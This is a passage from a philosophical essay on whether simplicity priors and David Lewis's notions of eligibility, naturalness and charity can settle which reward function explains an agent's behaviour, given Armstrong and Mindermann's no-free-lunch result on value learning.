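Suppose the intended pair is d bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. By Proposition 7, each degenerate pair is between 0 and c bits more complex than the simplest. Under a prior proportional to 2^(−K), the ratio of their probabilities then satisfies

2^(−d) ≤ P(intended) / P(degenerate) ≤ 2^(c−d).

If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, d is 0, and the intended pair may be up to 2^c times as probable as a degenerate one, which is about a million times for c = 20. With those odds, a machine would be unlikely to settle on a degenerate pair. But if the intended pair needs 1,000 bits more than a degenerate pair, it is 2^1,000 (about 10^301) times less probable, and the machine will give it almost no weight.

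The size of c is hard to estimate. The Python definitions of the indifferent planner and of R_π are 12 and 28 characters long, or 96 and 224 bits at eight bits per character. A more compact language would need fewer bits, but a few hundred seems a fair guess for an ordinary language. If c is 300, Proposition 7 allows the intended pair to be up to 2 × 10^90 times as probable as a degenerate pair. So the proposition, though proved, gives little reason to worry about degenerate pairs unless Conjecture 9 is also true. A larger c also makes the conjecture harder to satisfy, because the intended pair's complexity must then exceed that of the simplest pair by more bits.

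The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the novelty of the no-free-lunch theorem raised this problem about an earlier version of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. That version assumed that

l(π, B) > l(π) + 5C,

where l is the length of the shortest description, C is a constant much like c, and B is a function of the intended pair (here it is not Armstrong's program, though it seems to have had the same job of recording the person's biases). With C = 300, this says that describing B along with the policy takes more than 1,500 bits beyond the policy itself. The reviewer called this a strong assumption without a justification, and thought the 5 had been picked to make the proof work. C could be large, because it had to satisfy several inequalities at once, and the assumption grows stronger as C grows. The reviewer asked for upper bounds on it.

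The reviewer found the response's explanation of why B is complex convincing and raised the paper's score. The later proof defines its constant differently and no longer needs the 5. But Armstrong and Mindermann still give no figure for c, and ask only that it seem "intuitively low enough". The request for a bound was reasonable and still seems unanswered.

Even so, Conjecture 9 is probably true, because a few hundred bits isn't much. At eight bits per character, 300 bits is less than 40 characters of text, and even the sentence about unprompted bids is longer. Unless the shortest program for the woman's policy is organized around what she wants, any instruction for extracting her goals is likely to take more than c bits. This isn't a proof, since nobody can rule out a shorter instruction. But the argument assumes much less than Armstrong and Mindermann's picture of a vast catalog of biases,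 and it fits with the commenter's doubt that people contain a reward function.

Excluding the degenerate pairs by name wouldn't help much. Armstrong estimated that two bits of information would rule out all three, but he expected others almost as absurd to take their place. He thought that by the time someone had excluded those too, they would have specified the intended pair by hand.

### The opposite goal doesn't need the conjecture

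By Proposition 8, any pair and its opposite differ in complexity by at most c bits, whether or not Conjecture 9 is true. Armstrong cited this in the exchange as a reason to think that simplicity can't settle what an agent wants, however the argument about bias turns out.

Kokotajlo thought that this, too, would prove too much. One can take any theory, invert its parts so that the changes cancel out, and get a slightly longer theory that makes the same predictions. If this were a problem for Occam's razor, it would be a problem in every field. Armstrong replied that the razor works in other fields, so this field must be different.

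A machine that serves the woman's reward function will treat her very differently from one that serves its negative. Reversing the sign of every electric charge, by contrast, changes no electrical force, because the force between two charges depends on their product. Physicists can therefore treat the two versions as one theory in two notations, and nothing they build will work any differently.

The constant also limits Proposition 8, which allows the two goals to differ in complexity by up to c bits in either direction. The proposition therefore doesn't prove that a simplicity prior gives them similar probabilities. If each of the two minus signs adds 10 bits, the intended pair is about a million times as probable as its opposite, and a machine that maximized expected reward would do what is best for her.

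In practice the difference in complexity could easily be close to zero, and any that remained would come from the choice of notation. Replacing "max" with "min" turns a planner that picks the highest-scoring action into one that picks the lowest-scoring action, without making the program longer. Similarly, swapping the two signs negates a reward function that adds points for good meals and subtracts them for stomach aches.

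## What is eligibility, and how is it meant to settle what an agent wants?

Eligibility is how well suited something is to be thought or wanted. Lewis measured it by *naturalness*, the degree to which a property marks a real similarity among things. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983), he used eligibility to choose between interpretations that fit a person equally well, much as a simplicity prior was supposed to choose between compatible pairs. But a simplicity prior depends on the programming language, whereas Lewis thought some properties are more natural than others whatever language anyone uses.

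### Green, grue and degrees of naturalness

Lewis counted any class of possible things, however miscellaneous, as a property. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties, whether they are exact duplicates or completely different, so sharing a property doesn't by itself make things similar. Lewis called a small minority of properties "natural". Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties bear on what things can cause.

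The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the standard example of an unnatural property. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But a blue sapphire that stays buried until 2200 is also grue, and it doesn't match the emeralds in color.

Naturalness comes in degrees. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis ranked the class of silver things above that of metal things, with green things lower and grue things lower still, though even grue things rank far above most classes. He put the fundamental properties that physics discovers, such as mass and charge, at the top. Any other property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting it to the fundamental ones. The chains for cats and puddles are long, and those for utterly miscellaneous classes are far longer.

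If it takes 1,000 symbols to define green in terms of physics and another 1,000 to define blue, a definition of grue that uses both will take more than 2,000, because it also has to mention dates and examinations. But which property is simpler depends on which properties the definitions start from. Let *bleen* things be blue if someone examines them before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who took grue and bleen as basic could define green as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", which makes green the more complicated property. Lewis avoided this by requiring definitions to start from the perfectly natural properties, but he admitted in a letter that he had no theory of what makes a definition simple (quoted in Janssen-Lauret and MacBride, *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, 2019). Williams (2007) argues that eligibility can favor the wrong interpretation.

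### Why fitting the behavior is not enough

Lewis thought he needed naturalness because an interpreter can alter a person's beliefs and desires together without changing which acts come out best. He described an interpretation as a pair of functions, C and V. C assigns a probability to each possible world (a complete way things could be) and represents how the person would form beliefs in response to evidence. V scores each world by how desirable the person finds it.

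After evidence E, the desirability of an act is the average V, weighted by C, of the worlds in which the person receives E and performs the act. The pair of C and V *fits* if the person would perform an act with the highest desirability whatever evidence they received. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, C belongs to the planner and V takes the place of the reward function. The planner has to be rational, in that it always picks an act that is best according to C and V, but many interpretations still fit.

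Call two worlds *equivalent* if the person has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. No evidence the person ever gets can rule out one of them without the other. For a class k of equivalent worlds, let C(k) be the total probability of the class and v(k) the average of V within it, weighted by C. The desirability of act b after evidence E is then

Σ C(k) v(k) / Σ C(k),

where both sums run over the classes in which the person receives E and does b. Only the totals and averages matter, so an interpreter can exchange the C and V values of two equivalent worlds without affecting the fit.

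Suppose there are just two worlds in which the woman at dinner goes on eating. They differ only in what happens on a distant island that she will never hear of. The probabilities below are conditional on her eating:

| World | Sensible account: probability | Sensible account: V | Perverse account: probability | Perverse account: V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The islanders are happy | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −10 |
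| The islanders are in agony | 0.1 | −10 | 0.9 | 10 |

On the sensible account, the desirability of eating is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. On the perverse account it is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 10, which is also 8. If stopping has a desirability of 5 on both accounts, she keeps eating either way. But on the perverse account she believes the islanders are probably in agony, and she wants them to be. If she had thought the two worlds equally likely, the exchange would have reversed her desire and left her beliefs unchanged.

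Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, imagines that Mary orders mushroom soup, and that an interpreter credits her with wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is observing it. Asking Mary wouldn't rule this out. She may protest that she wanted ordinary mushroom soup, but perhaps she believes that "ordinary mushroom soup" means the kind that turns into a kangaroo.

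Looking inside her head wouldn't necessarily help either. Lewis's argument already allows an interpreter to use the causes and effects of her inner states, and the exchange preserves them. He called his simplifications "dire" because they left out intentions, changes in basic values and limits on logical ability, among other things. He conjectured that a more realistic version would still allow perverse interpretations, but he didn't prove it.

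### Long life and the Monday rule

Lewis's remedy was charity, which he now took to include a presumption that people's beliefs and desires concern fairly natural properties. An interpreter should presume that people expect emeralds to be green rather than grue, and that they have a basic desire (one for something for its own sake) for long life rather than for "long-life-unless-one-was-born-on-Monday", which for people born on a Monday becomes a desire for "life-for-an-even-number-of-weeks".

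For Lewis, the content of a desire is a property the person wants to have. A man born on a Tuesday who lives to 90 has the property the Monday rule describes, and so does a baby born on a Monday who dies after two weeks. A woman born on a Monday who lives 4,001 weeks, or nearly 77 years, does not. People who live long have much more in common with one another than people who satisfy the rule do.

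Suppose the woman at dinner was born on a Tuesday. As long as she knows this, both desires give her the same reasons to look after her health. They would give her different reasons if her mother told her that she had really been born on a Monday. Fit also depends on what she would do in that case, and presumably she wouldn't start counting weeks. But an interpreter could make the Monday rule fit by also attributing to her the belief that healthy people are more likely to live for an even number of weeks. Fit would then no longer distinguish the two desires, and the interpreter would have to use charity to choose between them.

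Lewis dealt with a puzzle of Saul Kripke's in the same way. *Quaddition* gives the same answer as addition unless one of the numbers exceeds a certain bound, in which case the answer is 5. Someone who has only worked with numbers below that bound seems to have done nothing that shows he intends to add rather than quadd. Lewis answered that quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so a person intends to add unless something counts in favor of quadding. He could intend to quadd if he made up his mind to, but he would have to think or say something that fits badly with an intention to add.

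Lewis thought this presumption holds because eligibility is part of what makes something the content of a desire. He denied that the presumption is a discovery about human psychology or a bold guess that interpreters have to make. This means nobody can defend it by showing that it usually gets people's desires right. His main argument was that thought has fairly determinate content, which he had no idea how to explain if all properties were equally eligible. That argument won't persuade anyone who suspects that desires are less determinate than they seem.

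### Does naturalness count directly or through charity?

Lewis wrote that desiring something consists partly in "the eligibility of the content". On one reading, naturalness makes a content more eligible whether or not wanting it is reasonable. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, describes the proposal this way, as a metaphysical constraint on interpretation, and doubts that it can apply to thought.

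The constraint is clear enough when an interpreter assigns meanings to words. If someone's theory contains the predicate "green", the interpreter can compare green and grue as possible meanings and prefer the more natural one. But Lewis interpreted a whole system of belief and desire at once, without assuming that the brain contains anything like sentences. The functions C and V assign numbers to complete worlds, and as Stalnaker points out, a pattern of behavior has no predicates for the constraint to apply to.

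Stalnaker considers allowing only belief states that a theory with fairly natural predicates could express. He doubts that this would exclude enough, because an interpreter can make almost any beliefs fit by adjusting the desires. The island example supports him, since "the islanders are in agony" is about as easy to express in natural terms as "the islanders are happy". A ban on gerrymandered properties would therefore not rule out the perverse account.

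Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that naturalness matters only because it affects what is reasonable. A person who has seen many green emeralds, and no others, has enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green. She would need more evidence to reasonably believe that they are all grue, so it is more charitable to interpret her as believing that they are green. Naturalness therefore helps determine what people think, and through that, what their words mean.

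The properties that matter for eligibility may not be the ones physicists find most natural. People can reasonably generalize about colors without special knowledge, though colors play little part in the laws of physics. Being an electron is highly natural, but Weatherson doubts that someone who didn't know this could reasonably infer one electron's mass from another's. He also compares the property of being in a world where all emeralds are green with that of being in a world where all emeralds are grue. Neither property makes things resemble each other, since everything in such a world has it. Weatherson concludes that Lewis would have used the kind of naturalness that makes generalizing reasonable if he had separated the two kinds.

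Weatherson's examples concern belief. Applied to desire, his account would suggest that the Monday rule is ineligible because caring so much about the day of one's birth is unreasonable. Eligibility would then include a judgment about what is worth wanting, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. If naturalness instead counts directly, the ranking depends on how things resemble each other, not on what anyone ought to want. That would suit anyone hoping to avoid normative assumptions, but only if Stalnaker's question about how to apply the ranking to V has an answer.

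### Was it only a theory of words?

Schwarz doubts that Lewis accepted the best-known version of his proposal. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis defended *reference magnetism*, on which the correct interpretation of a language balances making people's total theory of the world true against giving their words natural referents. He was answering Hilary Putnam, who had argued that almost any consistent theory comes out true on some interpretation. But Lewis said he was discussing the problem on Putnam's terms, and that it would be better to start with thoughts and then move to language. His own theory of language, which he had been developing since the 1960s, explained meaning by conventions about when to utter whole sentences.

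Janssen-Lauret and MacBride reply that Lewis meant what he wrote, and they cite his letters. In 1988 he called his view "inegalitarian-descriptivist", and in 2001 he wrote that fairly determinate content "requires reference magnetism". They see no conflict with his earlier theory, because conventions about whole sentences leave open what individual words refer to.

In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz answers that Lewis could have written these letters if he thought that naturalness affects language only through its effect on thought. Schwarz considers a footnote in another of Lewis's papers stronger evidence against his own interpretation. There Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought". Schwarz was 80 to 90% confident in his interpretation.

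This dispute matters less for desires, because both sides agree that Lewis applied naturalness to the contents of thought. Schwarz's doubt about whether the theory of thought needs naturalness at all is more relevant. People don't have a basic desire for a saucer of mud, but Schwarz points out that a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. Something else must therefore exclude the desire for mud, and it may also exclude the stranger desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo. Schwarz suggests replacing general principles with particular ones, such as that people do not want mud for its own sake. That may be enough for ordinary purposes, but the list of principles would have to be very long. A general preference for natural contents also covers strange desires that nobody has thought to list.

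### What Lewis's theory of desire requires

Elliott also gives naturalness a modest place in his reconstruction of Lewis's theory. On this account, everyday psychology specifies the causal role that a desire typically plays in creatures of the agent's kind, and the desire's content is a label that helps people keep track of that role. Elliott compares these labels to the numbers people use for temperatures.

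Fit requires the labels to match the causal roles, including how the agent would respond to evidence that never arrives. Karl may count as fearing clowns because he would run if he saw a red nose and silly shoes, even if he never sees them. Fit does not require him to be as rational as possible, because according to everyday psychology people are only roughly rational and make mistakes.

Several systems of labels can fit equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both work for temperature. The theory therefore adds limits on content, and Elliott finds that Lewis mentioned three:

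- Some basic desires, such as a craving for a saucer of mud, are unintelligible.
- Some hypotheses are too implausible for people to take seriously before they have evidence.
- Some contents are too gerrymandered for anyone to believe or desire without special reason.

Only the last of these concerns naturalness, and Elliott doesn't regard it as an essential part of Lewis's view. In the island example, the limit on basic desires matters most, because it counts against wanting strangers to suffer. Lewis only sketched these principles. He never worked out how a property's naturalness should affect the numbers in C and V, and Schwarz remarks on how little Lewis says about this.

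The remaining choice between interpretations has practical consequences, unlike the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which doesn't affect predictions about whether a lake will freeze. A machine that tried to give the woman what she wants, and could reach the island, would help the islanders on one interpretation and torment them on the other. Her behavior and the causal roles of her inner states are the same on both, so the limits on content have to settle what the machine should do.

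### Breaking ties or weighing against fit

Lewis left it unclear how much naturalness should count when two interpretations do not fit equally well. In the passage that introduces the Monday rule, he uses charity to choose among interpretations that "equally well conform" to the principles of fit. An interpreter would then consult naturalness only to break a tie. Elliott reads Lewis in roughly this way, with fit coming first and the other principles mainly breaking ties.

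Other passages suggest that an interpreter should weigh naturalness against fit. Lewis called for "give and take" between eligibility and other factors in interpreting language, and he said that someone who intends to quadd must do something that "tilts the balance". In *Putnam's Paradox* he wrote that eligibility and the truth of a person's total theory "trade off".

Suppose the woman takes dessert on 98 evenings out of 100 and refuses it on the other two, for no reason that anyone can find. One interpreter thinks she wants dessert and that the refusals were lapses. Another thinks she wants dessert except on those two dates. Suppose also that the first desire takes 20 symbols to define and the second takes 60, and that each interpretation earns a point for every evening it explains. If naturalness only breaks ties, the second desire wins by 100 to 98 despite its strange exceptions. If each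 symbol subtracts w points, the scores are 98 − 20w and 100 − 60w, so the ordinary desire wins whenever w is greater than 0.05.

Lewis gave no value for w. He called the terms of trade vague and accepted that this would leave moderate indeterminacy. If w is very low, any whim or slip can become part of what a person wants, and if it is very high, even a man who has resolved to quadd will count as intending to add.

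Someone who prefers a tie-breaker could reply that fit requires only rough rationality, so two lapses in 100 evenings shouldn't count against the ordinary desire. The two interpretations would then tie, and naturalness would favor the ordinary one. But the interpreter still has to decide how many lapses are acceptable, which is much the same judgment as choosing w.

The clearest statements in favor of weighing are about language, and Schwarz doubts that they express Lewis's own theory. What Lewis wrote about desires supports tie-breaking somewhat better, although the remark about tilting the balance is about an intention, not a word. On either version, naturalness can count against an absurd interpretation only if that interpretation assigns less natural contents than the sensible one does.

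## Which absurd attributions does eligibility rule out?

Eligibility rules out the claim that an agent wants to do exactly what it does, if its behavior is intricate. It doesn't rule out the claim that the agent wants nothing, or that it wants the opposite of its real goal, so charity has to exclude those.

Lewis used eligibility to choose among interpretations that fit equally well. Compatible pairs look like an ideal case for it, since they all yield the same policy. But Lewis wrote decades before anyone defined these pairs, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss his proposal. The verdicts below are therefore a reconstruction of what his principles imply.

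The two notions of fit also differ because a compatible pair may have a perverse planner, whereas Lewis's simplified principle requires that a person always do something she ranks at least as high as any alternative. Even the intended account of the woman at dinner fails this test, because she would rather leave when she is full but eats anyway. It passes only if fit requires only rough rationality, as Elliott reads Lewis. We can isolate what eligibility does by assuming that every compatible pair fits and leaving all objections to planners to charity.

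### Sixteen goals ranked by naturalness

Lewis measured naturalness by the length of a definition. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, suggests a toy version that counts the definition's logical connectives.

The toy measure is easy to apply to the woman's 16 possible reward functions, which give +1 or −1 to each combination of state and action. We can treat each function as a desire for whatever it scores at +1. We'll assume that "hungry", "full", "eat", "leave", "anything" and "nothing" are basic words, and the connectives are "and", "or" and "if and only if".

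| What she wants | Connectives | Reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Anything; nothing; to eat; to leave; to be hungry; to be full | 0 | 6 |
| One combination, such as being hungry and eating | 1 | 4 |
| Any of three combinations, such as being hungry or eating | 1 | 4 |
| To eat if and only if she is hungry; to leave if and only if she is hungry | 1 | 2 |

The intended goal is to eat if and only if she is hungry, so six other goals are more natural. Four of them ("anything", "nothing", "to be hungry" and "to be full") give both actions the same score in every state. An interpreter who always chose the most natural goal would therefore misidentify hers, and might conclude that she doesn't care what she does.

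This interpreter would also attribute the same goal to every person, animal and robot. By Theorem 1, every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner, so the most natural reward function is available whatever the agent does.

Lewis avoided this result because he equated ineligibility with "severe unnaturalness". Eligibility then gives us a reason to reject gerrymandered contents, but not to prefer the simplest one. On this reading all 16 goals are acceptable, since none is nearly as strange as the Monday rule. Eligibility can rule out a goal only when behavior is rich enough to produce a strange one.

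### Testing the pairs

Under the pair (p_π, 0), the woman wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. If the zero reward function has any content, it is a property that everything has, such as being identical to itself. Williams points out that identity is maximally natural when naturalness is measured by length of definition, because identity belongs to the logical vocabulary that every definition may use. If one objects that a property everything has doesn't mark any resemblance, then the woman has no desire, and an interpreter still can't reject the pair for giving her a gerrymandered one.

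This account can even satisfy Lewis's stricter principle of fit. If she finds all worlds equally desirable, every act ranks at least as high as the alternatives, so anything she does is rational. *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) sets out a model in which any assignment of numbers to worlds can represent a person's basic values, including a constant assignment, unless a further limit is added.

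The principle of charity limits which desires we can attribute to an agent by ruling out some basic desires as unintelligible. A person who has no preference between dinner and starvation is about as hard to understand as one who craves a saucer of mud.

Charity here has to mean more than making her rational. She has no regret under (p_π, 0), while under the intended pair she loses two points every time she eats when full. An interpreter who wanted her to be as rational as possible would therefore prefer the absurd account. But as Elliott notes, Lewis warned against interpretations that make people too rational.

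The pair that eligibility excludes is (p_g, R_π), on which she wants exactly what she does. A definition of this goal has to cover her whole life, including the train she misses and the words she misspells. The phrase "to do whatever she does" is short, but everyone does whatever they do, whereas R_π rewards one particular pattern of behavior.

Coining a word for the pattern wouldn't help. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2005) describes the same trick in physics, where someone invents a predicate that means "is such that my whole theory is true" and then states the theory in one short axiom. Lewis blocks the trick by requiring definitions to start from perfectly natural properties. Under that requirement, the woman's supposed goal is like the Monday rule with many thousands of exceptions.

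For the robot that only twitches, the corresponding goal is to jerk left on odd steps and right on even ones. This goal has a short definition, so eligibility doesn't rule it out. There is a better reason to deny that the robot wants to twitch: Lewis assigned contents to inner states that respond to evidence and cause behavior as beliefs and desires do, and a robot that calculates nothing has no such states. If another robot had them, and guarded its motor so that it could keep twitching, it might well want to twitch.

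Under the pair (−p_g, −R_π), the agent wants to avoid everything it does. This pair has almost the same content with the signs reversed. Eligibility rules it out for the woman but not for the robot. Charity rules it out for both, because an agent that always does what it ranks lowest isn't even roughly reasonable.

An absurd goal can be simple even when the behavior is intricate, though. The indifferent planner is compatible with any reward function, including very natural ones. Perhaps the woman wants only to be near the sea, but would live inland and eat dinner there whatever she wanted. Eligibility doesn't rule out this account, because wanting to be near the sea is a natural desire.

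An interpreter could also reach it without treating her as irrational. Elliott discusses an "option-fatalist", who is always certain that whatever she is about to do is the only thing she can do. Since she has nothing to compare it with, any desire is consistent with her doing it. He rejects this interpretation because it has her ignore evidence that a reasonable person would take into account. A woman who has often seen people push their plates away has evidence that she could do so too.

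Finally, the sign-flipped pair attributes the opposite of the intended goal. The toy measure never distinguishes a goal from its opposite, because every reward function in the table needs as many connectives as its opposite. For example, "eating" and its opposite, "leaving", need none, while "hungry and eating" and its opposite, "full or leaving", each need one.

People often want not to be ill or not to be late, so an interpreter who counted negation heavily against a desire would have to deny some very ordinary desires. This is so even if, as one might object, the negation of a natural property is usually less natural. Things that aren't gold, for example, have little in common, and Lewis lists "not golden" among the properties that a theory limited to real resemblances would leave out.

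The example of the distant island already involved a partial sign flip, and eligibility was no help there either.

| Account | Natural content? | Does eligibility exclude it? | What else counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing | Yes, or no content at all | No | Charity: people have some basic desires |
| Wants exactly what she does (intricate behavior) | No | Yes | Charity: nobody wants to misspell words |
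| Wants exactly what it does (twitching robot) | Yes | No | The robot has no inner states with the right roles |
| Wants to avoid everything she does (intricate behavior) | No | Yes | Charity: she always fails |
| Wants to be near the sea, but would act the same whatever she wanted | Yes | No | Charity: her desires make no difference |
| Wants the opposite of her real goal | As natural as the real goal | No | Charity: nobody wants to starve when hungry |

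### Scoring the desire or the whole theory

These verdicts depend on scoring only what the agent wants. Lewis's wording supports this, since he said the constraint concerns "the content - not the thinker", and a planner describes the thinker.

Williams thinks a bare restriction on contents would be ad hoc, because it would ban cases only for being unwelcome. He instead derives eligibility from Lewis's view of simplicity. Suppose a theory of what people's words mean is correct because it is the best theory of how they use them. Simplicity helps make a theory best, and a theory that assigns grue to a word is longer than one that assigns green when both are written in terms of perfectly natural properties. Eligibility is then just the simplicity of the whole theory. Williams was discussing words, but one can extend his reasoning to agents, where the whole theory describes the planner as well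 as the reward function.

His later paper contains another reason to score whole theories. People have many desires, and an interpretation that does well on one may do badly on another. Suppose three interpretations differ in what they say a man wants in food, company and sleep:

| Desire about | Most natural | Middle | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | A | B | C |
| Company | B | C | A |
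| Sleep | C | A | B |

Interpretation A beats B on food and sleep, B beats C on food and company, and C beats A on company and sleep. Comparing the interpretations one desire at a time therefore ranks them in a circle. Adding up the lengths of the definitions avoids this by giving each interpretation a single number. But an interpreter who does this needs a reason to leave out the planner, which is also part of the interpretation.

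Including the planner changes the ranking. Suppose the woman's intended reward function takes 300 symbols to define, her intended planner 600, and her policy 700. Suppose also that turning the policy into a planner or a reward function takes 20 more symbols, the greedy planner takes 20, and the zero reward function and a minus sign take one each.

| Account | Reward function | Planner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
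| Intended | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Sign-flipped | 301 | 601 | 902 |
| Wants nothing | 1 | 720 | 721 |
| Wants exactly what she does | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Wants to avoid everything she does | 721 | 21 | 742 |

An interpreter who rejects any desire longer than 500 symbols excludes the last two accounts. One who prefers the account with the shortest total length ranks both above the intended account, and ranks "wants nothing" first.

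Propositions 7 and 8 hold for this kind of score if the language can express their basic operations briefly. Williams's version of Lewis's language includes negation in its logical vocabulary, so the sign-flipped account is almost as short as the original.

The figure of 700 symbols assumes that Conjecture 9 is true. If the shortest definition of her policy instead uses her intended planner and reward function, it takes a little over 900 symbols, and so do the degenerate accounts. The intended account is then the shortest, and its opposite is two symbols longer.

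Williams shows that Lewis's proposal works against some deviant interpretations of language. On one of them, "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" refers to Billy, and every predicate is adjusted so that no sentence changes its truth value. Describing this interpretation requires describing the sensible one and then adding the swap. Williams calls such interpretations "parasitic" because they have all the complexity of the sensible interpretation and more.

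The sign-flipped account is parasitic on the intended account in the same way, although it adds very little to it. The degenerate accounts aren't parasitic, because one can build them from the policy without the rest of the intended account. So the argument that rules out the swap of Billy and the Taj Mahal doesn't rule them out.

An interpreter who scores only desires can exclude R_π but needs a reason to ignore the planner. Scoring whole theories provides a principled measure, but it may favor absurd accounts. On Weatherson's interpretation, naturalness matters because it affects what is reasonable. That would justify scoring desires separately, but it would also make eligibility part of charity.

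### Does it help that eligibility makes the desire hers?

A defender of Lewis could reply that Armstrong and Mindermann's results concern what an observer can infer, whereas eligibility is part of what makes a desire the agent's own. A simplicity prior is a guess about which pair is probably correct, so we can ask for evidence that it is a good guess. Lewis compared eligibility to his account of laws of nature, on which a regularity is a law because it belongs to the system with the best combination of simplicity and strength. Nobody then needs evidence that laws tend to fit into simple systems, because that is part of being a law. Similarly, he thought, a desire has the content it does because a high-scoring interpretation assigns it that content.

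This answers the question of why people's desires should happen to be natural, but it doesn't change which interpretation scores highest. The proof of Proposition 7 doesn't rely on observers or evidence, and it shows that the degenerate pairs come within c bits of the top-ranked pair under any c-reasonable measure of length. If such a measure determined what the woman wants and ranked (p_π, 0) first, she really would want nothing. That is absurd, so Lewis would have to reject the measure, just as an engineer would.

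Inference and constitution are even closer on the view that the correct theory is the best one. Williams thinks one advantage of this view is that it explains why theorists' methods work, since the truth is whatever those methods would deliver if someone applied them perfectly. But then a flaw in the methods is also a flaw in the account of what makes the theory true.

The defense matters more when two interpretations nearly tie. Under a 2^(−K) prior, an interpretation that is one bit shorter than its rival is only twice as probable. But if the highest-scoring interpretation is correct by definition, a lead of one symbol is enough to make it correct. The woman would then definitely want to eat when she is hungry, but only because describing the opposite goal takes an extra minus sign.

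Lewis did let a single disjunction count against quadding. But quadding treats large numbers differently from small ones, whereas the sign-flipped account differs from the intended one by a uniform reversal. If one symbol is too little to decide between the two accounts, they tie, and there is no fact about whether she wants to be fed or starved. It isn't believable that there is no such fact, or that one symbol settles it, so the ranking must depend on something besides length.

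The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires to predict its behavior. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts this with a "preference stance", which people take in order to satisfy someone's preferences. But an observer who takes that stance still needs a way to rank the compatible pairs.

### Is charity a normative assumption?

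Another defense is that charity rules out perverse planners from the start. As Elliott reads Lewis, everyday psychology defines beliefs and desires largely by their rational roles, so an inner state that reliably steered people away from food wouldn't be a desire for food. Calling it one wouldn't change that, just as a high reading on a thermometer built to show higher numbers on colder days wouldn't mean that the day was hot.

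The dinner table example shows how much a demand for rough rationality would exclude. With 16 reward functions and two states, there are 32 cases in which she might have to choose. In half of them eating and leaving score the same. In the other 16 one action is better, and the planners choose it this often:

| Planner | Chooses the better action |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 16 of 16 |
| Intended | 12 of 16 |
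| Indifferent | 8 of 16 |
| Sign-flipped | 4 of 16 |
| Anti-greedy | 0 of 16 |

If charity requires a planner to choose the better action more than half the time, it keeps the greedy and intended planners and excludes the others. If the woman's behavior is intricate, eligibility then excludes R_π, the goal that must be paired with the greedy planner. Of the pairs tested so far, only the intended one is left, so the two principles seem to complement each other well.

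Other planners also meet the requirement. One is the greedy planner, altered to return "eat, eat" for a single reward function, the opposite of the intended one. The best policy under that reward function is to leave when hungry and eat when full, so the altered planner's only mistake is eating when hungry. It chooses the better action in 15 of 16 cases, more often than the intended planner does. The altered planner and the opposite goal form a compatible pair.

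The same alteration makes any goal compatible with her behavior and adds at most two mistakes. Requiring rough rationality across possible goals therefore doesn't avoid Theorem 1.

The altered planner is like grue, because it is rational except when the agent has one particular goal. An interpreter could reject it as gerrymandered, which would mean applying naturalness to the thinker as well as to the content. But real human planners have many odd exceptions, so a strict limit on exceptions might exclude the intended planner too. The interpreter could instead assume directly that people don't want to starve when they are hungry. Lewis's charity allows this, since it favors attitudes that "we would deem reasonable" for someone who has lived that person's life.

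Either way, the interpreter relies on something that the woman's behavior can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative assumptions" to mean beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Charity consists almost entirely of such beliefs, so it is a normative assumption.

Lewis can accept this, because he always relied on charity. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves think that people must share normative assumptions. Their result applies to human observers as well as machines, yet people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes.

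It is an objection to anyone who hoped eligibility would make such assumptions unnecessary. It also raises the question of who "we" are when Lewis appeals to what we would deem reasonable. If Americans and Indians judge the same behavior differently, charity may lead them to interpret the same person differently. Lewis would then have to say whose judgment counts or accept that the person's desires are partly indeterminate.

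### Ties between sensible interpretations

Even if charity and eligibility together exclude every absurd account, they may leave several sensible ones. The woman at dinner may want to go on eating, or she may want to stop but lack the willpower. In the two-state example, the desire to eat is simpler by one connective, but the difference disappears if we describe the goals more realistically as enjoying the meal and feeling well afterward. Most interpreters could understand either desire, and the greedy planner and the intended planner are both too reasonable to exclude.

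A tie for best interpretation would leave her desires indeterminate, but Lewis's interpreter could first examine her inner states. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts his version of radical interpretation with Donald Davidson's, in which the interpreter has only behavior to go on. If the woman is in an inner state that makes most people put down their forks, but a habit of clearing her plate overrides it, the interpreter would have a good reason to say that she wants to stop. Fit would then break the tie before the interpreter considered eligibility.

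The same paper proposes working out AI systems' beliefs and desires in a similar way, from facts about their computation and environment.

Inner states may not settle other ties, because the candidates are too similar. The box of chocolates for which the woman bids $20 or $12, depending on a number, might be worth any amount in between to her. The nine whole-dollar values from $12 to $20 are equally natural and reasonable. With 200 such goods, there are 9^200 combinations of values, or about 10^191. If nothing in her brain favors one combination, then on Lewis's view there is no fact about which is right. For most purposes this matters little, because the possible values for a box differ by at most $8, but a machine that bids on her behalf has to choose one.

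## Can naturalness supply the right language for measuring simplicity?

Naturalness would give a principled reason to measure simplicity in one language rather than another. But the absurd pairs would still have short descriptions in that language, and ordinary desires would have very long ones.

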